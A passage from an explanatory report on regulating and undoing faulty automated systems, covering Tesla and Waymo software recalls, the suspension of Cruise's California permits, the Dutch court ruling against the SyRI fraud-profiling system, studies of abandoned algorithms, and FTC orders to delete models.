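Some software repairs are fairly easy to check. In early 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars that could lose power-steering assistance and corrected the fault remotely. Quartz (2026) reported that NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026. Engineers can test power steering by running the car. It is harder to establish whether a larger warning keeps a tired driver watching the road, because the effect depends on the driver and a convincing answer requires data on many drivers over many miles.

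The monthly crash count appears to have fallen by roughly three-quarters after the update, but the figures are hard to compare. In the last year or so of the original investigation, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the three types, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes of updated cars occurred over about four and a half months, or between four and five a month. The later count was preliminary, many cars did not yet have the update, and reports of recent crashes may not have arrived. Drivers may also have used Autopilot less, because the new warnings annoyed them or because they were suspended from using it. Fewer crashes for that reason would still be a benefit, but would not show that the remaining users were paying more attention.

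A better measure would be crashes per mile with Autopilot on, compared between cars with and without the update during the same weeks. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage in this form. The gradual rollout makes the comparison possible but biases it, because cars that received the update late tended to have older hardware or owners who put off installing it.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla learns of crashes through the car's mobile connection, mostly when they are violent enough to set off an airbag or similar device. Only 18% of crashes reported to US police set off an airbag. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports. Tesla said that a problem in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem.

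Even a well-documented crash can be hard to attribute. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not order recalls, examined a Texas crash in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. It found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. In another fatal crash, a 2024 Model Y left a highway in Missouri. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) notes that Tesla reported driver assistance was on but redacted its filing. An outsider cannot tell from such a filing whether the car warned the driver.

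If NHTSA closes the inquiry, that alone will not prove that the remedy worked, because the agency evidently also gives much weight to the severity of the harm. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the agency ended an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard. NHTSA's *PE22002 Close Resume* added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. The agency also closed an investigation of a feature for moving parked Teslas by phone, after software updates. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) put the number of reported crashes at about 100, none with injuries.

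A software repair by Waymo has also come under doubt. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into an update meant to stop the company's driverless cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the reported incidents came after the update.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medicine offers some evidence on whether testing before release prevents recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, were recalled a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning evidence that the device performs properly on patients or their data.

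This is a correlation, and makers that skip validation may also be careless in other ways. But the early timing suggests that more testing could have caught some of the faults before patients encountered them. Testing a repair before release could likewise catch faults early. NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had tested parts of the Autopilot remedy on human participants before release, and whether it had predicted how many crashes they would prevent. Good answers would help the regulator assess the remedy before another crash, though it would still need data from the road.

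## How Cruise and Waymo lost permission to operate

A driverless taxi company needs a permit to operate in California, so the state can take its cars off the road while the company is still working on a fix. In October 2023 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise never resumed its driverless service. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, from the state's freeways but let it keep operating on other roads.

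### Who grants and withdraws a permit

In California, the DMV decides whether a company's cars may drive on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers. According to CPUC (2026), a commission ruling on a Waymo filing, the commission's power over fares comes from a 2020 decision. A company can have one permission without the other. After the DMV expanded Waymo's territory in November 2025, CBS News reported that the company still needed the commission's approval before it could open in San Diego.

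The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering a service to the public. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, counts 36 companies with the first permit, six with the second, and three with the third. Under the new regulations, a company with ordinary-sized cars must test for 50,000 miles at each stage before moving to the next. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

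Until April 2026, the DMV could respond to a dangerous operator only by suspending or revoking its permit. It used this power against just two companies. The first was Pony.AI, whose test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021 after a rounding error shut down its driving software. The DMV quickly revoked the permit. NHTSA then investigated and accepted the company's software fix for the three affected cars. When the DMV returned the permit about a year later, it required a safety driver.

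In August 2023 Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV at first thought a suspension too drastic, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet. The 2026 regulations let the DMV impose such limits itself. It can restrict how many cars a company runs, how fast they go, and the areas, road types, weather and hours they drive in, and it can require a person on board. It can act when it has good cause to find that a company's driving poses an unreasonable risk, or when the company ignores a request for information. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

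The new rules are weaker on minor offences. Police can now issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The notice carries no set penalty. The Assembly's briefing contrasts this with a human driver's ticket, which carries a fine and can eventually lead to the loss of a licence. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the department depends on companies to report themselves.

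### The sanctions in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides some of the missing steps. It separates two roles that a robotaxi firm may combine. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the car's maker or the software's developer, is responsible for how the car drives. A licensed operator oversees journeys on which nobody in the car is responsible for the driving.

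The regulator can choose from a series of measures:

- A compliance notice tells the company to correct a breach of its obligations.
- A redress notice tells it to make amends for loss, damage or inconvenience it has caused.
- A monetary penalty punishes the breach. The Act leaves the maximum amount to later regulations.
- The regulator can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation or licence itself.
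- Prosecutors can charge a company that gives false safety information or withholds it, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or suffers serious injury.

The series lets a regulator act against a company that breaks the rules often but not dangerously. It also treats concealment as a separate wrong from the crash. This matters because a company that fears losing its whole business over a crash has a strong reason to hide the details. The scheme has no track record yet, since the government planned to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

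### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended at the car's first stop, and the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept the officials from seeing all of it. Even by this account, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its written crash report to NHTSA.

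The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, citing both the danger to the public and the misleading account of the crash. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. It stopped driverless service in the rest of the country two days later, although the DMV had no power there. In November it recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision. (The Assembly's briefing says in one place that the DMV revoked the permits and in another that it suspended them. It was a suspension, and Cruise could have applied to have it lifted.)

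The fines came later and were small.

| Date | Authority | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Withholding details of the crash | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1,500,000 |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | False report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |
| Total | | | $2,112,500 |

The last of these was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agreed to drop a charge if Cruise kept to certain terms for three years. Press reports put Cruise's separate settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million to $12 million, several times more than all the fines together.

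On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi service. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, and the fines amounted to about 0.02% of that. The $10 billion overstates what the suspension cost GM, because GM had spent most of it before the crash and Cruise was losing large sums even with its permits. GM attributed its decision to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition from other robotaxi firms.

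A more cautious estimate counts only the spending during the delay. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by winding the service down. At that rate, it spent over $1.1 billion on a business that could not carry paying passengers without a driver during the nearly 14 months between the suspension and GM's decision. This is about 500 times the total fines in the table. Some of the spending would have happened anyway, and some of it maintained technology that GM still uses, but even a tenth of the sum would be about 50 times the fines.

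Under the deterrence condition, fines of $2.1 million could not have made it unprofitable to hide the dragging if doing so protected a business worth as little as $100 million, even if discovery was certain. The possible loss of its permits was a large enough penalty to deter Cruise, but it evidently did not lead the company to disclose what had happened. Its managers may have thought a suspension unlikely because the DMV had imposed one only once before. They may also have feared that the full story would lead to one. A heavy sanction for a crash encourages a company to drive carefully, but it also gives the company a reason to say as little as possible after a crash.

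The suspension worked as incapacitation. The cars stopped at once, and in February 2025 Cruise confirmed that it would not return as a passenger service. But according to the Assembly's briefing, GM uses Cruise's technology to improve Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system in privately owned cars.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule in Austin and Atlanta. The cars often slowed down or stopped, then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

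In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a feature meant to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could classify a car waiting behind a stopped school bus as an obstruction and move it to clear the road. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September and began sending out a correction on 5 November.

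All 3,067 affected cars had the correction by 17 November, more than three weeks before Waymo filed the recall. Tesla needed about eight months to bring its Autopilot update to 97.6% of its cars, but Waymo owns its fleet and did not have to wait for customers to install the correction. Because Waymo controls the software on all its cars, a single faulty release had also spread to thousands of them within weeks.

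The repair reached every car, and the violations continued. Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, told Waymo in a letter that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, and complained that five came after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. Those five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November, when some cars were still waiting for the update.

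The later violations are harder to excuse. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the Austin total had risen to 24 by mid-January 2026. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. There were five more violations in the eight weeks after the rollout, or about 0.6 a week, which is less than half the earlier rate. The real improvement was smaller because schools were closed for part of that time. Waymo had expected a larger improvement. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

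At least one of the later violations had a cause that correcting the driving software could not remove. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it. Fixing this failure would require changing the assistants' training, or stopping the car from accepting such an answer when its cameras detect flashing lights.

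Fines also had little visible effect. An assistant chief of the school district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tended not to reoffend after a ticket. About 98% of drivers ticketed in the first term did not get a second ticket. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a typical driver meets a few school buses a week in one car, while tickets for all of Waymo's cars go to one owner. But the officer was right that a ticket does not change the software unless Waymo's engineers act on it. At $300 each, tickets for all 24 violations would have come to $7,200, so the company had little financial reason to hurry. Pressure from regulators and bad publicity probably mattered more.

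The district had proposed a narrower remedy, that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children were travelling to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to. According to the Tribune, Waymo refused the district's request.

NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into the repair covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update may still have helped, because the faulty software was on the road for only about two months, while any count that runs well into 2026 covers a much longer period after the repair. A proper comparison would need the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school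 bus in each period. Outsiders can't compare even the totals, because NHTSA keeps them confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If so, a later change may have fixed what remained of the problem.

### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following May, its cars drove into closed construction zones, some after passing ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The company then stopped freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars, according to *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026). Waymo updated the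 software and resumed freeway rides in late July.

The problem came back within about ten weeks. Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the most serious to 5 November, when three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

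On 11 November the DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, barring the company from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any California freeway. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" by repeatedly entering zones where people were working. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) adds that the incidents occurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other likely situations.

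By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Cruise had likewise gone beyond the DMV's order in 2023. A company that runs the same software everywhere would struggle to explain why a danger in San Francisco was acceptable in Phoenix, and a serious accident in another state would weaken its case for getting the permit back. One state's restriction can therefore have a national effect if the company cares about its reputation with regulators. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo still tests on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

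Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Claims Journal reported in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) that the company had finished the update for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on the freeway problem. Each recall appears to cover all 4,488 cars in the fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

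As of 30 November, Waymo had no final repair for the closed-lane problem. In the meantime, it kept its cars off freeways, a remedy that does not depend on the software recognising a construction zone. The DMV has given no date for a decision on the ban. NHTSA's inquiry into the school bus repair was also open, as was a federal investigation of a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

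### Whether restrictions put riders in more dangerous cars

Waymo says that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If this is right, taking its cars off the road could injure more people than it protects. Over a distance in which human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have 18. If a full suspension moved all of those trips to human drivers, it would cause 82 more injury crashes.

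Potter reports the figure as Waymo's claim about its rider-only miles, which are driven with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's interest in the result is a reason for caution, but robotaxi firms must report their crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check Waymo's crash record. Estimating the human crash rate requires more assumptions. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers estimated that rate from police records in the same cities and adjusted it for unreported crashes and for the streets where Waymo drives. Such adjustments could shift the result by some percentage points, but they are unlikely to account for an 82% gap.

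The 82% figure is much less informative about freeways. The 2025 study left them out. Waymo's public freeway service began only that November and stopped from May to late July 2026, so freeways probably account for few of the miles behind the figure. An average over mostly ordinary streets can't show how the cars behave at a closed freeway lane at night. It also doesn't count near misses. The 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't change Waymo's injury rate, but each one endangered the people working behind the barriers, who were not the passengers who benefit from Waymo's record elsewhere.

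It also matters which human drivers self-driving cars are compared with. The average includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. The British Act sets a higher standard, requiring safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The average is probably the better comparison for a passenger choosing between Waymo and an ordinary taxi. But a regulator deciding whether a known fault is acceptable has good reason to use the higher standard, because a careful driver would not enter a closed lane several times in six weeks.

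These considerations favour narrow restrictions over full suspension in most cases. Waymo still provided more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets after the freeway ban. If the ban leads a tenth of the passengers in the example above to choose a human driver instead, there will be about 8 additional injury crashes rather than 82. Some of the remaining passengers will have longer trips through more intersections, which adds a little risk. The pause that Austin's schools requested would have done even less harm, because it would have stopped service for only a few hours on school days. Waymo's overall safety record was a poor reason to refuse it.

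A narrow restriction requires a company that the regulator can believe. The DMV relies on the company's own data to decide when to lift the restriction, and it has to know about incidents to decide which roads or hours are dangerous. In October 2023, it had just learned from another agency that Cruise's account of a serious injury was incomplete, so it had little reason to trust what Cruise might report about a smaller fleet or a quieter part of the city. The DMV also had no formal power to impose such limits at the time, but a full suspension would have been defensible even if it had.

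## The court ruling that ended SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system

A Dutch government agency needs a legal basis to profile people with their personal data. In February 2020, a court in The Hague removed that basis for SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which combined government records to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government gave up SyRI, but its agencies continued to share data to select residents of poor neighbourhoods for checks.

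### How SyRI flagged people

Dutch agencies linked records to catch benefit fraud well before any law mentioned SyRI. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the English version of the judgment, describes a 2005 project that used water consumption to check the living arrangements of people on benefits in 65 municipalities. SyRI received its own statutory rules in January 2014, which let a group of agencies, such as a municipality, the tax authority and a benefits agency, ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run the system for a joint project. The agencies could supply 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, past fines and health insurance.

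A foundation that processes data for municipalities merged the agencies' files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then compared the coded records with a risk model, a set of indicators that each carried points, with rarer ones carrying more. A person or address whose score reached a fixed threshold became a potential hit. As one example of a suspicious discrepancy, the government described someone who received social assistance as a single person but a healthcare allowance for married couples. The foundation decoded the hits and passed them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who discarded false alarms and decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister sent reports on those cases to the agencies and could keep them in a register for two years. A report did not by itself stop anyone's benefits, but nobody had to tell the person about it.

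The agencies launched five projects from 2015, including two in Rotterdam and one each in Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

In Capelle, SyRI produced 137 reports on individuals at 41 addresses, but none of the reports played any part in an investigation. In a parliamentary exchange, Buitenweg and Van Ark's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg* (2019), the state secretary for social affairs, Tamara van Ark, blamed wrongly completed data fields. Rotterdam abandoned a trial of SyRI in the summer of 2019, according to DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019).

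### What the court decided

A Dutch lawyers' human rights group, two privacy organisations, an association of psychotherapy practices, a national council of benefit claimants and two writers sued the State over SyRI in March 2018. The trade union federation FNV joined them. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, wrote to the court that SyRI appeared to discriminate against poor people and minorities. The court ruled the claims of the council and the two writers inadmissible but heard the rest.

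The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows a state to interfere with it only as far as necessary for certain aims. The court agreed with the government that fraud weakens public support for social security, that the State should use new technology against it, and that the need was pressing. Nobody disputed the State's figures of €153 million in social security fraud and at least €500 million in welfare fraud. But the court found that the SyRI law did not strike the required fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy.

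The State's secrecy counted heavily against SyRI because it prevented the court from checking the government's other assurances. The State said that SyRI was a simple decision tree, not a self-learning system, but refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges could not tell how the model worked or whether anyone had properly validated it. They also could not rule out that it selected people based on income or immigrant background, a real risk in a system used only in poor districts. People who did not know that a report about them existed, or how the model had produced it, had little chance of contesting it.

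The State had some reason for secrecy, since a published list of fraud indicators would help some fraudsters. The judgment did not rule out a partly secret model if other legal safeguards made up for the lack of openness, but SyRI had few such safeguards. Each agency judged for itself whether its data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a project as a whole beforehand. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The court also found it hard to imagine any kind of personal data that SyRI could not use.

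It granted only part of what the claimants asked for.

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Declare SyRI's own rules (Section 65 of the governing act and Chapter 5a of its decree) not binding | Granted |
| Do the same for Section 64, which lets agencies share data in joint projects | Refused, because Section 64 taken alone did not breach Article 8 |
| Disclose the risk models used in two projects | Refused, partly because a separate administrative procedure was available |
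| Destroy all personal data collected for SyRI | Refused as too general and unsuited to a group claim |
| Ban the processing of personal data in SyRI | Not considered, because the court read it as concerning only the two writers |

The Hague court removed the State's authority to run SyRI under the existing rules, but it did not issue a decommissioning order, which would have required the State to stop using the system permanently. The ruling had the same immediate effect but left parliament free to write better rules. This method suits governments because they need legal authority to process personal data in this way. The only money the State had to pay was €3,250.51 in legal costs, plus interest.

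### What happened to the system and its data

Van Ark announced in April 2020 that the government would not appeal. In her letter to parliament, she confirmed that the State could no longer use SyRI in its existing form and would not consider new applications (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020). No projects were running, and no agency had applied for some time. Minutes published by the central government (Rijksoverheid, 2022) show that the steering group also ended a project to develop SyRI further.

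The ruling therefore stopped a system that was already idle. Van Ark admitted that SyRI had not proved itself and gave this as one reason for not appealing. She still wanted a new instrument with better privacy safeguards. Two years later the ministry dropped the idea because SyRI's former users saw no need for it, according to its *Brief van de Ministers van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2022). A more useful system might well have come back under a new law.

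The 2022 letter also reported that the government had destroyed all of SyRI's data within the legal time limits, and that the system had led to no investigation or enforcement. If so, the claimants got the deletion that the court had refused to order, though without the proof they had requested. But when a member of parliament asked how many deliberate violations SyRI had uncovered in Capelle, the ministry could not answer because it had already destroyed the project's data. A regulator that orders a company to destroy a model faces a similar problem if it has not first preserved the evidence.

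### Neighbourhood checks after the ruling

The judgment at first seemed to influence other agencies. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the national employment agency began reviewing its internal fraud systems in response, and that many municipal councils questioned the legality of local systems. The fund supports digital rights litigation, so it has reason to emphasise such effects. The tax authority also shut down a fraud-detection system, but that followed investigations by the data protection authority.

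In 2022, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its partner Argos found that agencies had used data to profile residents in dozens of low-income neighbourhoods. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes lists of risk indicators that included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. The agencies also analysed water and electricity use, cars, bank accounts and debts. One of the groups that had sued over SyRI said the practices it objected to had continued.

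In an internal note, the ministry objected that the journalists had drawn an unjustified link to SyRI (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2023). It had a point legally, because SyRI sent the agencies' data to the minister for central analysis under Section 65, whereas the joint inspections relied on Section 64, which the court had left in force. For residents, the difference was small, since in both cases agencies combined people's records without their knowledge and used undisclosed indicators to decide whom to check.

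The minister ordered an outside review, and in November 2023 the agencies stopped starting neighbourhood projects. The ministry's *Brief van de Ministers van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2023) allowed existing projects to continue, although Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust* says the government would halt them all. The existing projects had finished by November 2024, according to the ministry's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024), and no new ones were to start until the agencies had acted on the review's advice.

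The reviewers found that the agencies had some safeguards and were aware of the risk of discrimination, but did not know enough about how their partners selected personal data to share. They also found that nobody monitored whether the criteria flagged some groups unfairly often. The Hague court had raised much the same concerns about SyRI. SyRI did not return after the ruling, but the wider practice continued for years, and the pause came after press investigations rather than another judgment.

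### The data-sharing law that critics call "Super-SyRI"

As SyRI ended, the government was preparing a broader law on data processing by partnerships of public bodies and, in some cases, private companies. The SyRI claimants wrote to the cabinet about the bill in May 2020. Their letter, Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), said the core of the judgment was that SyRI lacked clear limits and effective safeguards against abuse. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* reports the law's nickname, "Super-SyRI", and accuses the government of doubling down on the same approach. The Senate passed the law in June 2024.

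The government argued that the law provided what SyRI's rules had lacked. The law names four partnerships and sets out the purpose, participants and kinds of data for each. People must check the results of automated analysis before a partnership passes them on, and the partnership must publicly explain the indicators or other logic behind the analysis. A committee advises on whether the processing is lawful.

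These provisions address the complaint about secrecy fairly directly, provided the public explanations are detailed enough for someone to contest a result. They do less about independence because the committee can only advise. The Hague court gave little weight to SyRI's steering group partly because its advice was not binding. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority urged the Senate to reject the bill.

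"Super-SyRI" is also a slightly misleading name. The four partnerships, which don't include the steering group behind SyRI, deal mainly with organised and financial crime, unexplained wealth, and people whose problems involve both care and the justice system. The law extends SyRI's technique of combining data across agencies, but the neighbourhood projects were a closer successor to its work.

### How other algorithms came to be abandoned

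Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. They found candidates through research articles, web searches, conversations with experts and three incident databases, including the AIAAIC repository. They chose cases that covered many fields and had enough public documentation for a timeline, and stopped adding cases when these no longer revealed new themes. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems, though a product used in several places counted as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it.

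The researchers describe six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be absent:

- **Discovery:** People learn that an algorithm exists or causes harm. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for over a year before the public knew.
- **Diagnosis:** Critics collect evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate how a proposed home-care algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
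- **Dissemination:** The criticism spreads. Oregon decided to drop a child welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story.
- **Dialogue:** The owner responds, sometimes by attacking the critics. An official at an eating disorder charity accused a user of lying about its chatbot's harmful advice, then retracted the accusation.
- **Decision:** The owner repairs, keeps or abandons the algorithm, or a court or new law forces it to stop.
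- **Death:** The owner winds the system down and may or may not correct its past decisions.

The owners of most of the abandoned systems chose to end them. Every case that a court or executive agency ended took significantly longer, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over cuts to home care. The SyRI case took 22 months from summons to judgment, and by then the system's rules had been in force for six years.

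Persuasion would not necessarily have been quicker in the cases that went to court. People usually sue when an owner has refused to stop, so the court cases are likely to be the difficult ones. Many also concerned government systems, which the researchers found took longer to be withdrawn than consumer products because the people affected often did not know about them. The 40 cases were also chosen partly for their documentation, so they cannot be used to estimate how often campaigns succeed.

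The study's account of the Dutch ruling is also unreliable. It describes an algorithm that falsely predicted fraud by thousands of people, and mentions payments of €30,000 to families. Both details fit a separate case, the childcare benefits scandal. In that case, the authorities wrongly accused more than 20,000 parents of fraud, partly with the help of a model that used dual nationality as a risk factor. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

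The findings on the last phase are more useful for judging remedies. In most cases where an owner abandoned an algorithm after using it, nobody reopened the old decisions. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in the same position. Systems also came back under new names. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the predictive policing product PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica, and another company later bought its technology.

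### Striking down automated decisions or sending them back

A US court that finds an agency's action unlawful can set it aside (vacatur) or send it back to the agency for correction (remand), and it can leave the action in force while the agency corrects it. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) considers how courts should choose when an agency has used AI. Remand may be enough for a procedural flaw, such as missing documentation, but the court may have to set aside a system's decisions if it has systematically denied benefits to eligible people. Caputo worries about setting aside the decisions of a system that handles a huge number of claims, because many of them may be sound and the agency may be unable to redo them all.

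Suppose an AI system has decided 100,000 claims, approving 80,000 and denying 20,000, and 3,000 of the denials are wrong. If staff can redo 500 claims a week, reopening every claim will take 200 weeks, nearly four years. Leaving every decision in force while the system is repaired will keep 3,000 eligible people without benefits. A court could instead set aside only the denials, which staff could review in 40 weeks. The Idaho settlement also protected people directly, by guaranteeing that those whose care an algorithm had cut would keep their original budgets.

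SyRI's flaws were largely in its procedure and safeguards, so Caputo's approach might favour sending it back to the ministry to fix. But the ministry could not have fixed them alone, because they lay in the legislation. Striking the rules down also caused little disruption, because nobody's benefits depended on SyRI. Arkansas officials, by contrast, had to quickly find another way to allocate care after a court ruled against their algorithm.

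Caputo also suggests remedies between these two. A court could order an agency to correct a specific failure, or let judges and the challengers' experts examine a secret model under a confidentiality order. In the SyRI case, confidential access would have addressed the State's concern that disclosing the model would help fraudsters, but residents still could not have used the model to contest a report.

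When a court sends a system back to an agency for repair, it also needs a way to check the repair. Caputo would have judges ask whether the agency had audited its system to a set standard, and would require public notice when an update substantially changed the outcomes. For agency-wide failures, he suggests that courts order outside audits of the agency's use of AI. Such a broad order might have covered the Dutch neighbourhood projects, which the SyRI ruling did not affect because it addressed only SyRI's own rules.

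## Orders by the US Federal Trade Commission to delete models

The Hague court refused to make the Dutch State destroy the data it had collected for SyRI. By contrast, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has since 2019 ordered companies to delete both unlawfully obtained data and any model they built with those data. Lawyers often call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because disgorgement is the surrender of profits from a wrong. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, found no court ruling on when a model deletion order is appropriate. The FTC's privacy cases nearly always end in settlements, so companies have not challenged its power to demand model deletion.

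### From Cambridge Analytica to Rite Aid

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, collected data on more than 50 million Facebook users through an app. It promised the app's users that it would not collect identifying information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs. It reportedly used the data to build psychological profiles of voters. In November 2019 the FTC found the company liable on all three counts of the complaint. The FTC's final order generally required the company to delete the data, and any algorithms that came from them, within ten days. The company also had to provide a sworn list of everyone who had received the data. Such a list shows where copies may be but does not prove that anyone deleted them.

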